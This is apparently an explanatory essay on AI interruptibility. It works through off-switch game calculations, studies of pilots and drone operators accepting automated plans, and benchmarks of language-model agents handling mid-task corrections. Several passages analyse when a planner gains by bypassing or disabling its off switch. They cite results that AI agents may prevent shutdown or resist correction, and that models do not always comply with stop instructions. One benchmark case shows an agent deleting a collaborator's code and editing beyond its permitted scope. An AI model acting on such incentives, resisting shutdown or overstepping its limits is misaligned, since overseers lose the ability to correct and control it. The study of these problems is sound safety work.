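Ignoring interruptions removes the planner's incentive to avoid them but gives it no incentive to allow them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a case where a robot does have an incentive to allow interruption. The robot doesn't know the value of a possible action to a person. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is the person's benefit, and being switched off is worth 0.

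Suppose the action is to take a route worth +6 if the road is clear (probability 0.7) and −10 if it is flooded (probability 0.3).

| Planner's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Drive the route without asking | 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to an operator who is always right | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2 |
| Defer to an operator who is right with probability q | 0.7 × 6q − 0.3 × 10(1 − q) = 7.2q − 3 |

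Deferring to a perfect operator is worth 3 more than acting, because the operator prevents a flood with an expected loss of 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad. If a fallible operator judges correctly with probability q, deferring is worth 7.2q − 3, which exceeds the 1.2 from acting when q is above about 0.58.

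The result holds only if the operator's decision is connected to the flood. If a faulty switch stopped the van at random, waiting would be worth only a fraction of 1.2, and the planner would do better to bypass the switch. The formula 9 + 5p makes the operator look like a faulty switch because it includes the minutes that diversions add but not the minutes they save.

Suppose instead that the operator diverts exactly the 30% of vans that would meet a flood, and that the flood adds 15 minutes to the road. The route through A still averages 10.5 minutes. The lane that bypasses the operator now averages 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 14.5 minutes, and S-B-G takes 12. A planner that modelled the diversions this way would choose the route through the supervised junction because it is the quickest.

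### How much the argument depends on doubt

The more confident the planner is, the more reliable the operator must be for deferring to be the better choice. If the planner raises its estimate of the chance of a clear road from 0.7 to 0.95, deferring is better only when q is above 0.92, and at 0.99 the threshold is 0.98. A planner that is certain will defer only to an operator who never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the robot has to estimate the person's preferences from what they communicate. In that model, when the person is fallible, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

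A high threshold is sometimes right, for instance when the only person in a driverless car is a toddler. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Such a robot would accept oversight more readily but do less useful work, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

However, a planner can be confident and wrong, and that is when the operator most needs to stop it. If the map assigns zero probability to a flood, the planner will calculate no benefit from consulting a dispatcher who makes even occasional mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in a robot's model of what people value can remove its incentive to follow a shutdown command. Carey suggests that obedience should rest on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly. In a van, that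 module might be a stop button that cuts the power without going through the planner.

The planner's uncertainty may also disappear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information. If the planner could find out about the road in another way, it might do best to disable the switch, learn what it could and then decide. One reply is that a planner with nothing left to learn would do what the operator wanted anyway. This holds only if what it has learned is correct, so it offers no protection when the planner is wrong, which is when an off switch is needed.

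### Private information, repeated trips and the cost of asking

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

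| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The assistant is sometimes right to act without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational. If it always asks, the user does best to approve only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

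In this example, telling the user which type of code it is solves the problem. The user could then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. In some cases, though, giving the person more information or allowing only limited communication makes the assistant defer less. This supports showing a dispatcher the planner's reasons along with its proposed route.

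A planner can also fail to stop when it should because the operator has information it lacks. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that guarantee that an agent learning a person's preferences will shut down when it should. One condition is that the agent knows what the person has observed. This condition fails if a dispatcher hears about a flood by telephone and the planner doesn't know about the call.

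*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on the off-switch game, examines games that last more than one round and games in which asking lowers the payoff. In the route example, if the operator is right 90% of the time, deferring is worth 3.48, which is 2.28 more than acting. If contacting the operator lowers the payoff by more than 2.28, perhaps because the van has to wait in traffic, the planner does better not to ask.

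Now suppose that asking the operator carries no penalty, but a stopped van also loses its later deliveries, worth v. The operator stops the van 34% of the time, sometimes by mistake, so the planner does better by acting without asking once v is above about 6.7. A pause that lets the van resume work keeps v small, so it gives the planner less reason to avoid the operator than a shutdown does.

### Whether obedience should be a separate rule

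Some philosophers doubt that uncertainty is enough to solve the problem, and others doubt that the problem is as hard as it looks. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that care about outcomes but not about whether they have tampered with their off switch. Under some further assumptions about rational choice, such an agent will prevent the switch from being pressed whenever it prefers the outcome of staying on, and will press the switch itself whenever it prefers the outcome of being off.

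Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. A request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also prefer to comply. The reply is most convincing when the request is urgent and the danger is great. A routine diversion is weaker evidence of danger, as the earlier calculation with an unreliable operator showed, and a planner that scores plans only in minutes gives no value to compliance itself. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports that current language models usually stop when told to, but the rate varies with the model and setting, and no model complied in every scenario.

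Thorstad also points out that removing the incentive can make an agent perform worse. One proposal is to train agents to have no preference between running for a short time and running for longer. In a small grid world, such an agent can press a button that delays its shutdown, giving it time to collect more coins. It presses the button only about half the time, no matter how many extra coins it could collect.

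Another solution is to rank obedience above the task instead of weighing the two against each other. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet five standard requirements for accepting correction across a class of environments where the agent can switch itself off or rewrite its own reward. It proposes separate rewards in a fixed order, so that the safety rewards act as hard constraints before the agent considers its task.

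For the van, obeying a diversion at A would be one such constraint, but it applies only if the van goes to A. If the lane that avoids the operator took 8 minutes on the map instead of 10, the planner would choose it because it was quicker, even if its cost calculation left out expected diversions. To keep the van under supervision, the designer would have to make A a compulsory waypoint and accept a trip one minute longer.

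## Experiments with pilots, dispatchers and operators of unmanned vehicles

Having an operator review every van's route helps only if the operator can recognise a bad one. The off-switch calculation used a fixed number for the operator's reliability, but in experiments that reliability depends partly on the planner, especially on when the planner shows its own route.

### Thirty pilots and three planning tools

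Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot spent about three hours with a simulated planning tool, half of that time in training, and decided how an aircraft already in the air should respond to a storm. The tool had a map of the United States with current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. It could hold up to four routes at once and computed the fuel, time and distance for each.

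The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions.

| Version | How a new route comes about |
|---|---|
| Sketching | The pilot clicks on one navigation point after another |
| Constraints | The pilot can sketch, or set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them |
| Automatic | The pilot can do all of this, but the computer first displays a route with no forecast turbulence or precipitation |

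All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. The computer's help was clearly useful in the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet. A line of storms blocked the way, and the gap to the south looked easier on radar, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. Nine of the ten constraints pilots and all ten automatic pilots went north.

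Layton and colleagues designed the third case so that the computer would recommend a bad route. The flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with storms scattered over a wide area and no trouble-free way around them. When the limits were set to no turbulence and no precipitation, the computer proposed an eastern route between two severe storm cells, which might have grown and merged. It proposed a more reasonable route to the west when the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation.

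The computer wrongly treated the forecast as certain, so it counted a gap in the forecast weather as open sky. The planner in the flood example wrongly treats its map as certain in the same way. Designers call such systems brittle, meaning that they work well in anticipated situations but can fail badly in others.

| In the third case | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
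| Worked out routes on more than one side of the weather | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer NASA report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, makes the more dramatic claim that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route, a difference of four pilots to one. The published paper gives no significance test for these choices. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.30 for the difference between the sketching and automatic groups, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

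The middle figure is also uncertain. In *Enroute Flight Planning*, a progress report from late in the data collection, Smith and McCoy (1991) counted none of the nine pilots in the constraints group on the eastern route. A tenth pilot could have raised that only to one, so the researchers must have reclassified at least two pilots to reach the published three. The difference matters for design because if the true figure is one or none, the trouble comes from showing an unrequested route, but if it is three, a requested route may be nearly as persuasive.

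The debriefing is better evidence than the counts. According to Smith and McCoy, the four pilots in the automatic condition who chose the eastern route concluded afterwards that it was a very poor choice. They had the knowledge to reject it but didn't use it in time. This rules out the explanation that they were more willing to take risks than the researchers.

The researchers also ran the experiment with airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. Smith et al. (1997) reported on 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. They concluded that a suggestion made early in a person's own evaluation can significantly affect how that person assesses the situation and compares the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly influence the person towards a poor decision. The larger sample makes it less likely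 that the effect seen among ten pilots was due to chance.

### How pilots came to accept a route they distrusted

Over-acceptance here means approving a route that the operator's own knowledge should lead them to reject. It may happen even when operators consider alternatives. In the third case, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out alternatives, more than in either of the other groups.

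Several participants noted the computer's eastern route, worked out a western one, and dropped it when they saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over its last third. They could think of no other alternative, so they went back to the eastern route. One pilot had compared the suggested route's fuel and time with those of the original plan before he looked at any weather. He later sketched a western route, rejected it for turbulence and took the eastern one, but said in the debriefing that he preferred the western route.

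These pilots judged their own route more strictly than the computer's. They required their western route to have no faults but accepted the computer's eastern route by default. None of them seems to have asked what would happen if the storms beside the eastern route grew. This is a human counterpart of the undo problem, since the pilot leaves the computed plan, finds one fault with the alternative and returns to the plan.

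The first case shows that a closer look at the map can prompt a pilot to question a forecast. All 30 pilots flew north of a line of storms on the way from Portland to the Chicago area. Eighteen of the 20 who could get a route from the computer took the one it proposed, which turned south soon after passing the storm. Only two of the ten sketching pilots flew that route, and six stayed further north. The difference was statistically significant, and Layton and colleagues traced it to the step where sketching pilots had reached a navigation point north of the storm and had to choose the next one. To do that they enlarged the map, which showed how close the southward turn came to the forecast storm. One pilot wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further north. Most of the pilots who could get a route from the computer approved the whole route on the national map, where it looked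 fine.

Either route was acceptable in that case, so the extra caution brought no benefit the researchers could measure. They admit that they hadn't predicted the result because, much like the pilots in the automatic group, they had overlooked the uncertainty of that storm.

Layton and colleagues argue that people should not always draw their own routes, and the results from the sketching group support them. The one sketching pilot who chose the poor eastern route did so without any suggestion. At each step he picked the navigation point that looked further from the nearest storm, and this led him between the two severe cells. He was also looking at the forecast for the first part of the flight, when he needed the current weather. Another sketching pilot went all the way round the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

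Smith and McCoy argue that whether a design is better depends on which situations arise, how often, and how the computer and the person each perform in them. They note that people are usually kept "in the loop" because designers make mistakes and can't foresee every situation, but that pilots and dispatchers also make mistakes and generate routes slowly.

The second and third cases allow a rough version of that calculation. Suppose a share p of flights resemble the third case and the rest resemble the second, and a dangerous choice is k times as bad as a merely inefficient one. Sketching pilots made the inefficient choice 40% of the time and the dangerous one 10% of the time, while automatic pilots made them 0% and 40% of the time. The average harm is then:

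sketching: 0.4 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × k × p

automatic: 0.4 × k × p

If the two mistakes are equally bad (k = 1), the automatic version does less harm unless more than 57% of flights resemble the third case. If flying between two severe storms is 100 times as bad as losing 8 minutes, that threshold falls to about 1.3%, and at 1,000 times it falls to about 0.13%. Groups of ten pilots are far too small to estimate these percentages reliably, and two cases cover little of the range of real weather. But the choice of design depends on how rarely the computer makes serious errors, and an experiment that includes such an error on purpose cannot measure that.

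Layton and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the computer shows the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They also suggest that the computer warn about or withhold a route that passes close to a developing storm. They didn't test either idea, and they caution that people may fixate on whatever set of routes the computer offers. The equivalent for the dispatcher would be to show S-A-G at 9 minutes beside S-B-G at 12. The two have no road in common, so seeing them together might at least prompt the dispatcher to ask what is wrong with the quicker one.

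### What an acceptance tells the planner

A planner that learns from its operators has to interpret acceptances as well as overrides. In the earlier flood calculation, one approval from the reliable operator (β = 1) lowered the planner's estimated probability of a flood from 0.1 to 0.015.

The automatic group was much less discriminating. Nine of the ten pilots took the computer's good route in the first case, and four of the same ten took its poor route in the third. If dispatchers approved clear roads 90% of the time and flooded ones 40% of the time, Bayes' rule would give:

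P(flood, given approval) = (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05

P(flood, given rejection) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.40

An approval therefore halves the probability, while a rejection quadruples it. These exact figures shouldn't be applied to dispatching, since they come from ten pilots and two different storms, but they suggest that a planner should learn considerably less from "yes" than from "no" when it has shown its own route first. An unattended trip is even weaker evidence than a "yes", though four of these pilots approved a route they later condemned even while paying close attention.

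The fourth case shows a separate difficulty with rejections. A single storm near Dallas lay on the route from Albuquerque to New Orleans. The shortest way around it was to the north, but the storm was drifting north-east, and pilots normally prefer to pass upwind of a thunderstorm. Going south took 3 minutes longer and used 368 pounds (about 2%) more fuel. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south, and three kept to the original track at a higher altitude. The version of the tool made no clear difference.

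Layton and colleagues don't count any of these choices as mistakes. Some pilots wanted to save time and fuel, and others were willing to use more of both for a wider margin. The comments that Smith and McCoy collected across the four cases show similarly varied motives: some pilots cared about passengers' comfort, some expected the wind to shift the storm, some considered the usual traffic, and some doubted the forecast.

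A planner given only the ten southern choices could reasonably infer that each of those pilots valued the margin at 3 minutes or more. It should not apply that value to the other 20 pilots or conclude that the northern route had become impassable. Layton and colleagues conclude that, since there was no objective way to say who was right, a tool should let people build and compare their own routes even when it also offers suggestions.

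### One operator and four unmanned vehicles

The pilots made one decision per case about one aircraft. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied operators who supervised several vehicles while a planner kept producing new plans. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, one person was responsible for a simulated helicopter-type drone, a fixed-wing drone, a boat and an armed drone. The vehicles had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

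The operator decided which tasks belonged in the plan but didn't steer the vehicles, which divided the tasks among themselves by auction. Each vehicle bid the amount by which a task would improve the score of its own plan, and the task went to the highest bidder. If a search would add 4 points to the boat's plan and 6 to the fixed-wing drone's, the drone would take it. The vehicles could later swap tasks without asking the operator. Refuelling times were hard constraints, so a vehicle had to reach base before its fuel ran out, whatever the operator wanted.

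When no task was urgent, a vehicle could search. The planner divided the area into cells and kept, for each one, a probability p that it held an undiscovered target. After a vehicle had observed a fraction f of a cell, the planner updated the probability:

new p = p × (1 − f)

If a cell had a 40% chance of holding a target and a vehicle had seen half of the cell, the chance fell to 20%. The probabilities also spread to neighbouring cells over time because the targets moved. The vehicle then chose the path likely to reveal the most new targets. The computing time grew exponentially with the length of the path, so the planner planned only four waypoints ahead. It couldn't account for the benefit of crossing the map to a promising area.

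An operator could make up for this by marking the distant area as a search task, which then entered the auction like any other. This overrides the plan by changing the planner's list of goals. It lasts longer than an order to drive to B because a search task stays on the list until a vehicle completes it or a later plan leaves it out.

The operator reviewed new plans on a screen that compared the current schedule, the planner's proposal and a working version that the operator could edit. To insist on a task, the operator dragged it into the middle of the screen, and the planner tried to fit it in. If time, fuel or a higher-priority task prevented this, the task popped back out. The working version began as a copy of the planner's proposal, not of the schedule the operator had last approved, and the proposal could leave out a change the operator had made earlier. The operator would therefore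 need to check that the change was still there before pressing accept.

### The gain from human guidance

Each participant completed three ten-minute sessions. The planner prompted them to review a new plan every 30 seconds in one session (about 20 prompts), every 45 seconds in another (about 13) and every 120 seconds in the third (about 5). Cummings and colleagues compared the participants with a "perfectly obedient" operator who responded to every prompt, accepted every plan and never added a search task.

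| Measure | Participants compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time that found targets stayed tracked | No measurable improvement on the planner, which managed 79% to 99% |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

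Operators helped where the planner was short-sighted but added nothing where the work was fast, exact calculation. They also found more targets at the longest interval without covering more ground, so they were choosing better places to look or better times to return to them.

However, the 50% figure comes from nine of the 31 participants. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time, and the researchers left them out of this comparison because the nine had performed significantly better. The figure therefore reflects what good supervisors can add. The average gain for all 31 would presumably be smaller, and an employer who had no way of choosing operators in advance would get that average.

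The obedient operator is also a less natural baseline than it sounds. One person played the part in 27 sessions, generally clicking within half a second. The nine participants changed about 30% of the proposed plans and could also add searches whenever they liked. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. If most of the benefit came from added searches, the result supports giving operators a way to supply missing information but is little evidence about rejecting plans. A planner that looked more than four waypoints ahead might also leave less for the operator to add.

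### How often to ask

Each prompt to consider a new plan gives the operator a chance to override the planner, but also takes them away from other work. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, analysed how participants responded to these prompts. Rapid replanning could cause high workload and eventually worsen the whole system's performance. Operators who did badly tended to disagree with the planner about when to consider a new plan and to have a low opinion of unmanned aircraft. Participants with video-game experience cooperated more and did better.

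The paper concludes that operators who ignore the prompts and impose rapid replans increase their own workload and make the vehicles perform worse. Nobody assigned participants to cooperate or not, so the causation could also run the other way, with operators ignoring prompts because they are already overloaded. For the nine who cooperated, the prompting rate made no significant difference to workload. They were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which earlier research found that performance can drop.

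Two features of the set-up probably made frequent prompts look worse than necessary. Participants had a single display, so opening the schedule screen hid the map. Vehicles also searched when otherwise idle, so a longer wait between plans gave them more time to search and increased the area covered, even under the obedient operator. Some of the benefit of less frequent replanning was therefore unrelated to human attention.

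In normal use, the system would prompt the operator only when a new plan promised to be at least 10% better than the current one. This threshold reduces trivial interruptions, but it wouldn't prevent the undo problem. For the van at B, the flooded route takes 7 minutes on the planner's map and the safe one takes 8, so switching back to the flooded route counts as a 12.5% improvement. The system would prompt the dispatcher to reverse their own override and show them that figure. A planner should at least mark such a proposal as a return to a route the operator has already refused.

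### Letting operators set the rate

If the best rate depends on the person and the moment, one remedy is to let operators choose it. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, added a dial to the same simulator so that operators could set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or switch the prompts off. Twenty-nine people, aged 18 to 31, each completed three 15-minute sessions, which began with the dial at 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

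Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions. Clare and colleagues compared their settings by average interval, weighting each interval by how long it was in force. An operator who spent 5 minutes at 30 seconds and 10 minutes at 120 seconds would average (5 × 30 + 10 × 120) / 15 = 90 seconds.

| Starting interval | Operators who changed it | Mean of the average intervals | Median of the average intervals |
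|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 17 of 29 | 65 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 16 of 29 | 70 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 21 of 29 | 102 seconds | 93 seconds |

The starting interval significantly affected the intervals operators went on to use. If they had used the dial to reach a preferred rate, the three rows would look alike. When the starting interval was 30 or 45 seconds, the median operator's average was exactly that interval. The calculation leaves out ten sessions in which the operator switched the prompts off at some point, so it omits some of the people who most wanted to be left alone.

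A higher starting rate also led to significantly poorer performance by the whole system, even though the operators were free to lower it. Clare and colleagues found that operators adjusted the rate to keep their workload in check, but this didn't correct a badly chosen default. Operators didn't reliably favor the slower rate. More of them changed the 120-second setting than either of the others, and in the earlier experiment people generally hadn't been able to wait the full two minutes before replanning.

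This suggests that the designer of a planner for a dispatch office should test several default rates, start with one that works, and let dispatchers adjust it. The right default will probably be different in a dispatch office, because these operators divided their attention between targets, messages and weapons approvals in 15-minute sessions, and more than half of them had already taken part in an earlier experiment with the simulator.

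### From the simulator to real decisions

Some of these findings would have been hard to get outside a simulator. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of how AI might support pilots who have to choose another airport, notes that such diversions are rare but very disruptive and costly. An airline might wait years for ten pilots to meet the same storm with the same bad advice, and it would still have no matching group of pilots who had met the storm without the advice. The simulator also let Layton and colleagues hear the pilots' reasoning as it happened, so they could distinguish pilots who hadn't looked at the alternatives from those who had looked and then fallen back on the computer's route.

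How often people accept or reject suggestions is much less likely to carry over. No pilot was actually going to fly through the storm, and real consequences might make people more careful. Every pilot in the automatic group also saw the poor suggestion third, after two good ones that may have led them to trust the computer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggestion from the effect of the order. In service, a pilot might see hundreds of sound suggestions before a bad one, which could make over-acceptance worse. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines didn't agree automatically in their daily work. Aerospace America reports that they accepted 32% of a route planner's suggestions in a six-month trial, although that figure alone can't show how many of the refusals were right.

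The pilot experiment also couldn't show the undo problem, because each case ended once the pilot chose a route. The computer never had to replan for an aircraft that had left its suggested path. In the third case, one pilot chose a western route knowing he might have to change it as the weather developed, but he never had to. The vehicle experiments continued after each override, with a new proposal every minute or two at most, but Cummings and colleagues measured area, targets and workload, not whether the next plan kept the operator's changes. The simulator recorded every operator action, so a similar experiment could count how often operators had to put the same task back.

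## Tests of language-model agents interrupted in mid-task

In April 2026, Zou, Miao and colleagues released InterruptBench, a set of tests of interrupted agents. Their paper, *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), illustrates it with a user who asks a web agent to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent opens an online map, enters downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and requests directions. The user then adds that the trip should start from Randyland, also in Pittsburgh. In one run, the agent acknowledges the message but leaves downtown in the "From" field, so it reports times for the wrong route. In another, it changes the field, requests new directions and reports the new difference between walking and driving times.

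An agent can acknowledge an override in one sentence, but to act on it, the agent has to find and recompute every result that depended on the old information. In the map example, the destination stays the same, but both travel times depend on the starting point. The van's planner in the flood example recomputes its route from an uncorrected map. The web agent has the right starting point in its conversation, but the form still contains the old one. Both end up with the old route, and the web agent's mistake is probably harder to spot because the agent has just confirmed the change.

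### One message, 60% of the way through

InterruptBench has 165 tasks on working copies of five websites: a forum, a code-hosting service, a shop, a shop's management pages and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task as an opening request and a later message, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. The later message supplies a detail missing from the opening request (an addition), corrects a mistake in it (a revision) or withdraws an extra condition (a retraction). The request and the message together always amount to the original task, so the original answer key still applies.

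Each agent first worked on only the opening request. The researchers then replayed the first 60% of its actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed, calculated from the paper's counts of successes and failures. The figures in brackets are for runs without the message. All six models date from 2025.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
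|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Revisions are the clearest test, because the models almost never succeeded without the message. Retractions are the weakest, because Opus 4.5 completed 50 of those tasks without the message, although the researchers meant every message to be necessary. It completed 85 with the message, but 44 of those were tasks it also completed without it, so about half of its successes are little evidence that it can handle an interruption.

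Agents that recovered usually did so quickly. After an addition, Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks within ten further actions and 55% within thirty. Compared with the run without the message, the number of actions hardly changed, from 1.0 fewer for Opus to 0.8 more for Sonnet. The amount of generated text changed more, with Haiku producing about 1,700 more tokens per task (44%) and Opus about 140 more (8%). Much of Haiku's extra text went into tasks that it failed with or without the message. Because a retraction left one fewer condition to meet, Opus took 12 actions on average instead of 20.

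Zou and colleagues also spread the missing information over three messages of mixed types. Opus 4.5 completed 5% of the tasks with no message, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with all three. The rise comes from information that the task needs and that the user could have supplied at the start, so it doesn't show that interrupting an agent helps it. Without the messages, the request is incomplete or wrong and the answer key is for a different request, so an agent that did exactly what the user had asked would usually fail.

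The paper doesn't report a run in which the agent had the complete request from the beginning, so we can't measure the effect of the interruption itself. Three corrections may be harder to handle than one. Opus completed 42% of the tasks after the third message, compared with 52% to 55% in the single-message tests, even though the final request was the same. Haiku showed no such drop. The paper also treats the fall in DeepSeek's score from 21.2% after the second message to 20.6% after the third as meaningful, but the difference is a single task.

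### Conclusions that outlast the request

In September 2026, Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested eight models on 125 tasks, including programming, arithmetic and database queries (*When Users Change Their Minds*, 2026). Each model received the final request either in one message or through a conversation in which a simulated user added, replaced and withdrew requirements. In the hardest version, the share of fully correct answers fell from 59% with one message to 18% with a conversation for Claude Opus 4.7, from 61% to 22% for GPT-5.4 and from 63% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every model lost at least 34 percentage points.

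Conversations with changes of mind scored 0.47, while control conversations with just as many turns but no changes averaged 0.73, close to the 0.78 for a single message. Conversation length alone therefore doesn't explain the lower score.

One explanation is that agents keep conclusions they drew from a request after it is withdrawn. Suppose an agent plans the route S-A-G, calculates that the van will arrive in 9 minutes and books the next delivery for after that. The dispatcher then closes the road from A to G. The agent may remove the road from its route but keep the booking, which still depends on the road even though it doesn't mention it. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often did leave a withdrawn item out of their final answer, so checking only that the item is gone would miss some failures. In function-calling tasks, agents commonly put the new value in the wrong place.

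The proposed remedy is a second model that keeps a list of the requirements still in force and deletes conclusions that rested on withdrawn ones. With Qwen3.5-122B doing the tasks, this raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.47. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.55, still well short of 0.78, perhaps because the model could still read the old conversation. It is also unclear how much the list itself contributed, because plain recaps using the same amount of computation did not score significantly differently from the full system.

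The size of the loss varies a lot between tests. In July 2026, Tack, Laban and Neville (*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*) tested models in conversations with six changes each. GPT 5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% on school mathematics, but only from 86% to 80% on software repairs, where Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86% to 84%. Three other models scored zero on the repairs after the changes, partly because at least some of them had used up the tool calls the researchers allowed.

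Training seems to matter too. *SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes search agents that find the evidence for a user's new question and then answer the old one. For example, an agent might identify the Harlem Globetrotters as a player's team, be asked how many countries the team has played in, look that up, and reply with the team's name. The usual training rewards an agent for answering the question it started with. When the researchers inserted new questions during training, accuracy on interrupted searches rose from 11% to 31% for a small model and from 37% to 45% for a slightly larger, newer one. Neither model got worse at ordinary searches.

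An agent should not discard its whole plan after an interruption, because some of it is usually still valid. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes training a research agent to work out what a message changes and what it leaves in place. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this for navigation agents, in which an urgent errand arrives partway through a list of tasks. After the errand, the agent should go on to the next unfinished task from its current position, without returning to its earlier position or route. This rule is right for a van that has gone to B to collect a parcel. However, the agent finishes its current task before it starts the errand, which would be too late if the current task were taking the van into a flood.

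### Coding agents in late 2026

The best evidence on more recent models comes from software. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) let an agent work on a repair, saved its state and ran it twice from that point, once undisturbed and once after a change. The change might be a colleague's edit, a new requirement, a tool that now worked differently or an outdated test result. The study used 120 scenarios and made each change at nine different points. All 17 systems did worse after the change. These are the five that did best without a change, as of October 2026.

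| System | Success without a change | Success after a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 13% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31% | 12% |

One of their cases shows the undo problem in code. While GPT-5.6 Sol was repairing Django, a framework for building websites, a collaborator added a function that controlled when the software could combine certain operations. The agent used the function at first, then deleted it while fixing the original fault. All 39 original tests passed, and only a separate check for the collaborator's function caught the deletion.

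The fall in the table overstates how often a change spoils the finished code, because the runs with a change had to pass additional checks. In one case, the agent's repair passed the original tests, but the run counted as a failure because the agent had not checked the current evidence again after its edits. The agent had also edited more than it was allowed to. All 17 systems scored zero in the scenarios with outdated evidence. When a user had edited the code directly, Fable 5.1 scored 61% on a measure that mostly requires success both with and without the change. The strongest systems did worse when the change came late. GPT-6 Astra's score on that measure was 20 percentage points lower when the change came at the last three points in the task than when it came at the first three.

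For five of the systems, Huang and colleagues tried announcing the change, letting the agent reread the current state, and deleting the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised scores by 6 to 9 points, but only to 11% to 18%. Deleting the old conversation helped most in four of the five systems, which fits the finding that an accurate list of requirements isn't enough while the old conversation remains. But deleting the conversation, like restoring a checkpoint, can also remove the operator's reasons.

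### When the correction may be wrong

An agent that always kept the user's edits would have passed the Django check, but it would do badly in the test in *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026). *SWE-Touch* inserted plausible but faulty edits into the code an agent was working on, with a message attributing them to the user. Each edit would break the software even after the correct repair, so the agent had to remove or rewrite it. In August 2026, these edits lowered the success rate of nine models by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT 5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%, but Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 57% to 41%. The faulty code remained in 63% of the failed runs.

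An agent can't pass both tests by following a fixed rule about deferring to people. It has to judge each edit against the task, which a coding agent can often do by running the software. A route planner often can't check an edit against its map, because the dispatcher may be correcting an error in that map.

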